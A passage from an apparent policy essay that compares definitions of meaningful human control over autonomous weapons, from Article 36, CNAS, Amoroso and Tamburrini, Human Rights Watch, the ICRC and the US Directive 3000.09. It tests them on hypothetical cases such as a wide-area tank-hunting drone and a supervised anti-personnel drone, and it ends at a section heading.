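Neither organization offered its definition as a substitute for a ban. Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", wanted a "robust definition" to be the central focus of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so it saw the standard as a way of drafting the ban. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it.

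### Three tests and three weapons

The 2013 paper does not explain what would make a definition robust. A standard meant to replace a ban should probably pass at least three tests. Reviewers in different countries should reach the same answer from the same facts. The definition should classify hard cases as well as easy ones. And it should still work for systems its drafters did not foresee.

A ship's close-in gun such as Phalanx easily meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition, since the crew decide when to activate it, supervise it and can turn it off. Whether it meets Article 36's definition depends on what counts as one attack. If the crew switch the gun on as a salvo of missiles approaches and off again afterwards, one positive act has started one attack. If they leave it on for a week in dangerous waters and it fires on three separate days, nobody took a positive act to start the second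 and third attacks. Article 36 did not condemn such guns. It noted that the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long the guns run, and it complained that British doctrine set no limits on location or duration.

A good definition of human control should permit a homing missile that follows an aircraft the pilot has picked, because such a missile is not an autonomous weapon. Both the 2013 list and Horowitz and Scharre's components permit it. Roff and Moyes's "timely intervention" is harder to satisfy, because nobody can recall a fire-and-forget missile. They allow for this by accepting that another system or process may intervene instead of a person, within picoseconds if necessary. That could permit the missile, but it could also permit a weapon supervised only by another computer.

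The drone that searches a wide area for armoured vehicles is the hardest of the three. If it destroys one vehicle and then, without a new order, another 40 kilometres away, Roff and Moyes would say that it has moved to a second attack outside human control. But they admit that the law does not settle how close together the targets of one attack must be or how long it can last, so a government could call the whole search a single attack. Horowitz and Scharre set no limit on area or time. They would ask whether the operator knew enough to be sure the action was lawful, and two competent officers could easily disagree about that.

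The definitions work fairly well for the gun and the missile, which were hardly in dispute, but they leave the drone to individual judgment, and people can start from very different ideas of human control. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that autonomous control is a form of human control because people write the weapon's software. On this view, a weapon may be under meaningful human control with nobody in or on the loop, if its developers have shown that it will respect the commander's intent and the law. One reader objected that programmers cannot anticipate what a learning weapon will learn. The author replied that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn, but conceded that it was unclear whether they would need to foresee every change in its behaviour.

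### A small search and a large one

An example with invented figures shows how much the search area matters. Suppose a drone hunts for armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a target. In a search of 2 square kilometres it encounters 20 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrong targets is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. In a search of 200 square kilometres, which includes a couple of towns, it encounters 4,000, and the expected number is 4. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one rises from about 2% to about 98%.

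Suppose also that each area contains ten real targets, and that the drone recognises nine of them and has enough munitions to strike everything it matches. Almost every strike in the small search then hits a real target, while about four strikes in thirteen in the large search hit civilian vehicles.

Both searches use the same drone, software and operator, so a reviewer who looked only at the weapon could not tell the searches apart. Better engineering could help, but the large search would be as safe as the small one only if the rate of false matches fell to one in 200,000. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 600,000 civilian vehicles past the drone without a mistake. Even this assumes that mistakes are independent. If a common local lorry matches the target profile, the drone may attack every one it encounters.

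Both definitions give a sensible answer at the extremes. Roff and Moyes warn that a wider area, a longer period and a more complex environment will probably make it harder for a commander to predict the outcome. By Horowitz and Scharre's definition, an operator who expects to hit four civilian vehicles can hardly be ensuring that the attack is lawful. The small search looks acceptable under either definition. But a search of 20 square kilometres that meets 300 civilian vehicles would hit an average of 0.3 wrong targets, which means roughly a one-in-four chance of hitting at least one, and neither definition settles whether that risk is too high.

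Roff and Moyes think drawing this line is a political choice, not a technical one. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) tried to narrow the choice with a set of questions for the officials who review new weapons. Officials would ask how specific the target profile is and what else might match it. They would also ask whether the commander can limit the area and time enough to judge what each strike would mean, what the weapon can report back, and whether anyone can switch it off or change its instructions. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter running time. The paper also calls for a new review when engineers reconfigure a system, for example by connecting a remotely piloted drone to a separate computer that chooses its targets.

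These are good questions, and they should help the standard stay relevant as technology changes. But Article 36 acknowledged that they don't clearly separate enough control from too little. Each government would answer them for itself, and some would do so in secret. Britain, for example, did not publish its weapon reviews when Article 36 wrote its first paper.

### Different levels for different weapons

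Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, think it is a mistake to search for a single formula. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), they argue that any uniform rule will be too lax, like the Dutch "wider loop", or too strict, like a demand for human approval of every shot.

They ask instead what the human is there to do, and give three answers: to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, to ensure that a court can hold somebody responsible for a crime, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires depends on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. Their second article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), uses five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

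| Level | What people and the program do | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets that people chose in advance, or for attacks on people where no civilians are present |
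| 4 | The program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By agreed exception, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target is really a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception internationally and write it as an "if-then" rule. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates in a sufficiently predictable setting, then a supervisor with the power to abort is enough. The ability to loiter, learn, or operate in a swarm counts against an exception.

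These levels sort the three weapons better than either earlier definition. The ship's gun belongs at level 4. The homing missile and a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks belong at level 1, because a person has already picked the target. The wide-searching drone would need a person to choose each target, and so would Harpy, whose newer version can search for radars for up to nine hours.

Brimstone, a British missile, is a borderline case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" the operator has marked out. The operator must believe there are valid targets in the box, but the missile selects which ones to hit, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it. They report that an early version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force then asked for a version with laser guidance so that a person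 could select the target. At least one air force has therefore applied much the same rule without a treaty.

The scheme also does better on the other two tests. Reviewers will probably agree more easily on whether a weapon has a confirm button than on whether its operator has adequate information. A new kind of weapon falls under the strict default until states decide otherwise, so the rule still applies as technology changes. However, the exception for very tight limits at level 5 is somewhat vague. The search of 2 square kilometres might qualify, but the article gives no figure that would settle it.

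Having a button does not guarantee control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people tend to trust a machine's choices too much. They would therefore require states to train operators to doubt the machine, and to build weapons that show the basis for each proposed target in terms people understand. In 2019 they conceded that such explanations were hard to get from weapons that rely on machine learning.

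Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for systems like Phalanx would reassure governments that fear an overly strict rule. They also expected states to agree more easily on levels of control than on a definition of the weapon. That expectation looks weaker now that the expert group has a description of the weapon, agreed in September 2026, although EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the description's wording leaves key questions unresolved.

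This standard itself contains a ban, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants a standard in place of a ban. It prohibits nearly all weapons at level 5, and the proposal is to put it in a binding treaty. Governments that refuse a ban would therefore have much the same reason to refuse this standard. The scheme is more precise than the earlier definitions largely because it prohibits more weapons.

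### Objections to the phrase

Many critics consider "meaningful human control" an empty label. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a clear definition it could become "an empty platitude" that seems to settle the matter while everyone means something different by it. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reports that Russia objected that the phrase merely politicised the discussion, and that the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "responsible governance". Kakko also reproduces a list of terms that delegates used in Geneva in 2018, whose six qualifiers, from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns, from "control" to "validation", can form 48 different phrases.

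Article 36 replies that the adjective "meaningful" is a placeholder. "Sufficient" or "necessary" would do as well, and diplomats would still have to decide what the control consists of. This is a reasonable defence of the phrase as a starting point for talks, but Article 36 thereby concedes that a treaty containing only the phrase would decide very little. Kakko's own reply is more substantial. It is that the phrase already excludes the case where a person sits in front of a screen and answers yes or no to a computer's suggestions without any independent reason to doubt them. Roff and Moyes and Horowitz and Scharre also exclude this case, so the phrase has some agreed content, though much less than the argument for replacing a ban needs.

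Other critics accept that "meaningful human control" means something but think it adds nothing to existing law. McKendrick, Nasu and Korpela also consider existing law sufficient. A British minister likewise told parliament in 2013 that humanitarian law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban.

The British doctrine note held that an aircraft could lawfully attack without anyone approving the target, provided that its control system applied the legal principles properly. Article 36's standard is meant to forbid attacks in which people have only set the parameters, so it differs from the law as the note interpreted it. Roff and Moyes add that technology can broaden what the law treats as one attack. If armed forces start to call a month-long patrol one "attack", a single decision at the beginning could satisfy every legal duty that applies to an attack, even though the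 commander would know almost nothing about the later strikes. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent this. It would need its own limits on area and time to do so, because a standard that applies to "each attack" would also cover the whole patrol.

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of meaningful human control, and the reply works for only one of them. Some people see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that soldiers can obey existing law. Others see it as a separate rule, which could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with every other rule. The principle would be easy to accept but would stop few weapons that the law now permits. The separate rule would meet much the same resistance as a ban.

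### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

The definitions still differ after more than a decade of work. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, finds that states and organisations still propose standards ranging from direct human oversight to control through programming, and attributes this to the imprecision of "meaningful". *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which covers AI in general, defines control as meaningful only if it lets people assign responsibility for what the system does. That is close to Article 36's third requirement, but a weapon reviewer would still have to work out how much an operator must know before it is fair to blame them.

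*Meaningful Human Command* describes meaningful human control as an operator directly supervising the system and being able to intervene. Read literally, this is stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because a fire-and-forget missile would not meet it. The paper prefers "command", in which a commander sets an aim and some limits, and the machine decides how to proceed.

Its fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and when the vehicle's message does not get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards. Going ahead seems sensible for an ambulance. If a weapon exceeded its limits in the same way while out of contact, Article 36 would presumably say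 that nobody controlled the attack, whereas a supporter of "command" might say that the machine had served the commander's intent.

Official usage is divided too. The United States directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the expert group has also moved away from "meaningful". But ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, still called on states to preserve "meaningful human control".

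The most exact definition so far concerns autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that chooses its own targets and actions within limits a state has set. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score meaningful human control from 0 to 1 in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. The score is weighted by how well the state understands the weapon (25%), how well it can predict the weapon's actions (25%), how well it can override the weapon (30%), how much time it has to intervene (10%) and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards (10%). The required score rises with the probability that the target is civilian, from 0.875 when that probability is 85% to 0.98 for a wholly civilian target such as a hospital.

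Volt Typhoon, a campaign that kept hidden access to American infrastructure for at least five years, scored 0.66, the highest of the eleven real operations they rated. A hypothetical, well-governed system scored 0.91, which met the lower pass mark but not the higher one.

A total can also hide a serious weakness. A weapon with perfect marks for everything except override, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 overall and clears the lower pass mark. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require reviewers to check each element separately. Cook's test, which also lets strengths offset weaknesses, might need a similar safeguard.

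Judges can still disagree when they use numerical ratings. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative, and no court has adopted the ratio of military advantage to harm that they use to set the pass mark. Their failing results hold up under small changes in the ratings, since every rating would have to rise by more than 0.2 for the best of the real operations to pass. But the imaginary system drops below the lower pass mark if each of its ratings falls by slightly more than 0.035, and two honest reviewers could easily differ by that much. Manufacturers that must meet a pass mark also have an incentive to build weapons that only just meet it.

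## Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross: prohibitions built on human control

The main campaigners for a ban have never treated human control as an alternative to one. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) argue in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo for the diplomats in Geneva, that a ban on fully autonomous weapons "amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control". In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor O'Connell reasons in the opposite direction, from control to a ban. O'Connell starts with a strict standard proposed by Noel Sharkey, which resembles the demand for full awareness of each attack that Horowitz and Scharre rejected, and concludes that control at that level "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems".

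If the campaigners wanted only meaningful human control, a strict enough standard would prevent every use of a weapon that their ban would prevent. That was roughly their position in 2016. Human Rights Watch (2016), in a report answering sixteen objections to a ban, asked states to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. A standard that covered only use would have left out little of that ban except the development and production of such weapons. The treaty proposal that Stop Killer Robots circulated in November 2019 went further by including a second prohibition, on autonomous weapons that target people, which applies regardless of how much control humans have.

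### The campaigners' treaty

Docherty's February 2020 briefing for the campaign, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, outlines the proposed treaty, which would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor readings. The treaty would begin with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this duty governs people's conduct rather than a particular kind of machine, it should still apply to technology the drafters did not foresee. "Use of force" also includes policing, which the law of armed conflict does not govern.

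The two prohibitions cover development and production as well as use. The first bans weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control, such as a system whose machine learning is too complex for its users to understand. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives two more examples: a weapon whose users cannot limit where or how long it runs, and one whose mission can change without human approval. The second bans weapons that select and attack people, "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control".

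The treaty would impose positive duties for the remaining weapons, which people could use with or without enough control. States might have to make sure that operators understand a weapon before activating it, set minimum levels of reliability, or limit the area and time of each use. These duties would apply to a drone that is acceptable over 2 square kilometres of empty ground but not over 200 square kilometres that include towns. Docherty expects the treaty to leave Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence alone, since they shoot at munitions within tight limits and a person can override them.

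Only this treaty's prohibition on targeting people would work without a definition of meaningful human control. The treaty would have no usable general duty and no first prohibition, and its positive duties would have no clear purpose.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) gives a definition of meaningful human control that shares several parts with Roff and Moyes's, such as predictable technology and the chance to intervene. It adds time to deliberate and limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates. No part is enough by itself. Docherty prefers the word "control" to "judgment" because judgment is only thinking, and a person can judge correctly and still be unable to stop the machine.

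### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC starts from existing law and reaches a similar proposal. Its position paper recommends prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. A weapon may be unpredictable because of its design, as with some weapons that keep learning after activation, or because of the circumstances in which it is used. The paper also recommends prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to attack people directly.

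All other autonomous weapons would be legal under tight restrictions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. States would have to limit how long each weapon runs, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

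The ICRC also proposes an answer to the problem of the month-long patrol that an army calls a single "attack". In its view, a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, and all of these attacks begin when somebody activates the weapon, so the user must assess each one beforehand.

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to add two paragraphs to its draft. According to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the first would forbid states in all circumstances to develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. (The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines a mine in nearly the same words.) The ICRC argued that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as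 civilians. It also warned that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them.

The second paragraph would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only temporarily, because of their use or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but not once it returns to its ordinary route. A weapon activated while the bus is carrying troops could strike it after it has returned to civilian use. Earlier drafts, including that of December 2025, contained a similar restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

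A control standard and the proposed prohibitions also differ on which objects may be attacked. Suppose an operator has watched soldiers move into a hotel and sends an autonomous weapon against it for the next ten minutes. The operator is well informed and the time is short, so the attack might well satisfy a control standard. The ICRC's paragraph would still forbid it, because a hotel is not military by nature.

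The ICRC nevertheless called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) took a similar line in August, finding material in the text for "cornerstone rules on meaningful human control" while complaining that states had not dealt with anti-personnel weapons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes that prohibition as critical for protecting civilians but does not expect states to fill the gap soon. These organisations evidently think a control standard is worth having without the prohibition. They don't think it does the same job. (The report that the expert group adopted in September was weaker still, or "significantly watered down" in the words of Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).)

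### A supervised weapon that attacks soldiers

The rules diverge in a hypothetical case. Enemy infantry hold a trench on a ridge. The villagers left months ago, and reconnaissance drones have watched the ridge for two days without seeing a civilian. A commander releases one armed drone over one square kilometre for ten minutes. Its target profile is a person carrying a rifle, and it can strike at most four times. After selecting someone, it waits eight seconds before attacking, and an operator watching the video can abort the strike.

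| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's 2013 list | Probably permits | An informed person starts the attack and answers for it |
| Horowitz and Scharre's components | Permits, if the drone is well tested | The operator decides knowingly and has had training |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels | Forbids | For attacks on people, a person must at least approve each strike |
| The campaigners' treaty | Forbids | The weapon selects people as targets |
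| The ICRC proposal | Forbids | The target profile represents people |

If the operator has a confirm button instead of an abort button, the drone fires only with approval. It is then no longer an autonomous weapon, and all five rules could permit it. In this case, the disagreement over anti-personnel weapons therefore depends on whether the drone fires when the operator does not respond.

A standard of control would leave the gap open if it required only an abort button. Requiring a person to approve every strike on a human being could close it, but that requirement would meet the same resistance as the prohibition.

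The ICRC objects to the drone on legal grounds because soldiers can become protected within seconds. To a sensor, a man who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like a man about to aim it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently, or crawl toward the enemy to find a medic. The ICRC notes that even states disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France read as surrender and Canada and the United States read as a wish to negotiate. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

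That is a claim about risk, and good supervision reduces risk. An operator who is watching one drone and has eight seconds has a reasonable chance of noticing raised hands. The objection is much stronger when one operator supervises many drones. Suppose the operator needs four seconds to judge each target, and twenty drones each select one person a minute. The operator can judge only 15 of the 20 targets, so at least a quarter of the strikes go ahead without a proper check. The ICRC warns that using such weapons in swarms could leave no survivors, which may violate the ban on denying quarter. But a standard could cap the number of drones per operator, so this danger does not by itself show that a complete prohibition is necessary.

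Human Rights Watch answers cases like the ridge differently. It argues that one can nearly always describe a situation in which a condemned weapon would be lawful, but that armies rarely limit its use to such situations. Defenders of cluster munitions used to cite strikes on isolated targets in the desert, but armed forces then used the munitions widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a good reason to distrust the ridge as a guide to policy, but it is a prediction about how armies behave, based on a weapon that no operator could stop after launch.

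### Dignity

Other arguments for prohibition are meant to hold even if supervision works. The best known is that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so letting it choose whom to kill violates human dignity. O'Connell compares this to the mechanised slaughter of cattle and argues that a person needs to be present at any decision to take a life. O'Connell believes even a psychologically impaired soldier would show the victim more respect than a machine that imitates compassion.

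Artillery is the obvious difficulty for the dignity argument, because a shell kills whoever is standing where it lands, and the gunner may never see them or think about them. Few people believe that this makes artillery illegal, and it isn't clear why a soldier on the ridge suffers a greater indignity from a drone that an operator is watching than from a shell. Critics quoted by Human Rights Watch add that a weapon should be judged by whether it can comply with the law, not by whether a human moral agent is involved.

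The campaigners can reply that a shell does not classify anybody, whereas an autonomous weapon turns people into data such as weight, heat or sound and kills those who fit the profile. It could be set to select them by age, gender or race. This difference is real, but a weapon that proposes human targets from the same data and waits for approval also classifies people, and the treaty would apparently allow it. The 2016 memo also held that meaningful human control "protects the dignity of civilians and soldiers alike". If so, dignity requires a strict standard of control, but the claim that dignity rules out the supervised drone as well needs a further moral argument.

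Many people seem willing to take that step or a similar one. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 56% of respondents opposed developing and using fully autonomous weapons, most often on the grounds that people should always make decisions about life and death. The survey had 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, or about 19 per country, which is too few to show much about opinion in any one of them. In a 2013 survey in the United States, 68% of those with a view were opposed, as were 73% of active-duty military personnel. Neither result shows what people would think of a weapon with an attentive supervisor.

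### Police, armed groups and dictators

The argument that autonomous weapons would spread better distinguishes a prohibition from a standard of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch quotes the 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers, who feared that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. A dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and Human Rights Watch points out that autonomous weapons would remove this worry. The standard would not protect the crowd, because the dictator could have full control of the weapons and still use them to kill.

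The strongest reply is that a ban would not help either. In *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, Callender (2017) argues that a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries, while rogue states and terrorists would keep building the weapons. Callender, then a defence researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones use face recognition to murder senators and students. Small programmable drones and face recognition were already on sale. Callender thinks states should work on good practice and the lawful use of autonomy instead of "an unachievable ban".

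Callender also remarks that the drones in the film killed only the people they were told to kill, so the villains were the humans who sent them. That is true, but it counts against relying on a standard of control, because the murderers had control over whom the drones killed. Limits on production and transfer might still help by stopping factories from making such drones by the million, though they would not stop a competent group from assembling fifty from commercial parts. A ban would therefore achieve more if the main danger is mass-produced weapons rather than improvised ones, and mass production matters more for attacks on the scale the researchers feared.

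Terrorists will not follow good practice, so it has the same weakness that Callender sees in a ban. The prohibition would also restrict law-abiding states less than Callender suggests. They could still use autonomous weapons to shoot down hostile drones and missiles, because these targets are objects and are military by nature. They could not use them to attack enemy soldiers without an operator's approval, which could be a serious disadvantage for an army whose radio links keep failing. Human Rights Watch replies that remotely operated weapons already provide precision and keep soldiers out of danger. It acknowledges that autonomous weapons could work without a communications link, but regards this as a danger in itself.

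### Accountability

Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone would go to prison if an autonomous weapon killed a family. The machine has no criminal intent. The commander did not order that strike and may have been unable to foresee or prevent it, so the rule that holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes would be hard to apply. Programmers are guilty only if they meant the weapon to commit crimes. Victims who sue instead face government immunity, which in the United States extends to contractors who built a weapon to official specifications.

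Critics answer that someone can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each engagement, and that it would be wrong to give up weapons that save lives just to always have someone to blame. The first argument is convincing for careless commanders but weaker for careful ones whose weapon does something nobody expected.

The memo by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, though, largely settles the choice between a standard and a prohibition in favor of a binding standard. The two organizations argue that mandatory human control would close the accountability gap. An operator who chooses when a weapon fires can be liable for the result, and a state could make it a crime to use any weapon without meaningful control, whether or not anyone was harmed. This argument gives no extra reason to prohibit the drone on the ridge, which had a named operator with eight seconds to press "abort".

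### The clarity of a simple line

If autonomous weapons are regulated rather than banned, outsiders have to find out how large the search area was, what the operator knew and whether civilians were nearby, and then argue about whether the human control was good enough. Human Rights Watch argues that if all use is unlawful, monitors can skip most of this, and that the stigma attached to the weapon may influence even countries that never join the treaty. Governments are unlikely to do the policing themselves. In 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a process for reviewing the legality of new weapons, and of none that had stopped developing a weapon because it failed its review.

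"Never let it select people" is much clearer to engineers and commanders than "keep meaningful control". It helps monitors less, because the evidence left after a strike may not show whether a person chose the target, as with the Harop that destroyed a bus. The rule is also hard to apply to some target profiles. A profile for military trucks contains no people, yet striking the truck kills the driver, and a profile for motorcycles is close to a profile for their riders.

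The prohibition therefore removes some disputes that a standard would cause, mainly about how much control is enough, but leaves the dispute about whether anyone was in control at all. A ban on production would help more, since inspectors or whistleblowers could find target profiles for people in a manufacturer's code. Docherty's briefing calls for reporting and "rigorous verification measures" but does not describe how they would work.

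The ICRC's best answer to the charge that only the law-abiding would obey a ban is that the most successful bans came before any army had fielded the weapon, so none had to give it up. Its examples include certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. It adds that a prohibition on targeting people would fit current practice, which is mostly to attack objects. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon, as Human Rights Watch concedes, and the time left to ban autonomous weapons before armies field them may already be running out, since activists report that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few wars. The ICRC itself blames the survival of anti-personnel mines on military powers that will not renounce them before their potential enemies do. Once armies depend on autonomous weapons against infantry, they will probably be just as reluctant to give them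 up.

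## The United States directive: a standard of human judgment without a ban

The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, but since 2012 it has had a written standard for its own, Directive 3000.09. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the United States has no ban, the directive's record is some evidence of what a standard achieves by itself.

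Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS definition with Michael Horowitz, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, as Scharre (2023) recounts in *NOTEWORTHY*. Horowitz was the official who explained the 2023 revision to reporters. The revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without putting major new limits on the weapons.

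### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected, either individual targets or "specific target groups" such as one formation of tanks. Both kinds must allow for appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, unless they are exempt.

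The exemptions cover three uses. An autonomous weapon can defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, or defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided it attacks only objects and an operator can stop it. It can also act against objects by non-lethal means that do not rely on physical impact. The directive does not apply at all to some weapons, including mines and cyber weapons. Horowitz said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

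| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Crewed warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | No | It defends a crew and attacks only objects |
| Microwave device that stalls the engines of vehicles it selects | No | It is non-lethal and acts only on objects |
| Naval mine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |
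| Drone that searches for one model of tank | Yes | It selects its own targets and no exemption fits |
| Supervised drone that attacks riflemen on an empty ridge | Yes | It selects people |

The directive's exemption for supervised defences resembles the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for weapons like Phalanx. But they would forbid the ridge drone, while the directive refers it to three officials, who may approve it.

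### A tank-hunting drone in the review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone for places where the enemy jams radio links. The drone would spend up to 40 minutes searching 20 square kilometres for one model of tank, and would dive into the first one it found. The operator would choose a type of target, not a particular tank or formation, so the drone would be autonomous. It would need senior approval because it would not defend anyone against an incoming attack.

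Before formal development starts, the Army must get approval for the design from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a test plan that covers an enemy's attempts to fool the drone.

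The drone must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get instructions from the operator. Jamming blocks contact with the operator, so the engineers would have to make the drone break off by itself, for instance when the 40 minutes are up or when it can no longer determine its location.

The Army can build and test the drone only if the officials approve, and it must get a second approval before using the drone in operations. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The Army, which needed only plans for the first approval, must now show how the drone performed in realistic tests and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must be trained in its limits, lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody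 must watch for changes on the battlefield that could make the drone fail.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt supply trucks as well, it will probably need both approvals again, because the directive requires a new review when the targets differ substantially. A substantial change in the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures also requires a new review.

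The Army might still avoid the senior review in two ways. The first is a waiver, which any of the four senior officials can request from the deputy secretary of defense in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or give the waiver an end date. But the waiver lifts only the approval procedure, so the drone would still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

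The second way is to change the instructions for using the drone. The Army could commit to launching it only after an operator has spotted a particular formation, and only where other tanks are unlikely to come into the sensor's view. The same drone would then count as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that the department already fields some weapons that can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need specific approval before they use such a weapon autonomously. But nothing in the machine enforces the limit, so a unit that is losing a battle may be tempted to ignore it.

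### Judgment instead of control

American officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive requires people to be involved in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. Once those decisions are made, the weapon can operate by itself. The primer also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

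Homing missiles support this reasoning. A pilot who fires one exercises judgment but has no control over its last few seconds, and few people would want the pilot to steer it by hand. According to another American paper from 2018, automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is right, more manual control could sometimes make an attack less accurate and more dangerous to civilians.

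Docherty objected that a person can judge correctly and still be unable to stop the machine. The directive partly addresses this objection by requiring clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. The department's principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive does not expressly require a way to recall a weapon after launch, so the officials could probably approve a drone that is out of contact for 40 minutes if it can break off an attack by itself.

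The directive doesn't give a figure for acceptable mistakes either. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets none itself. Like Article 36 and CNAS, it leaves open the earlier case of a search of 20 square kilometres with a one-in-four chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, although it does name the people who must decide. That may be enough for a single government. But several governments would each appoint their own officials, who could reach different answers without any of them breaking the rule.

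### What the officials may approve

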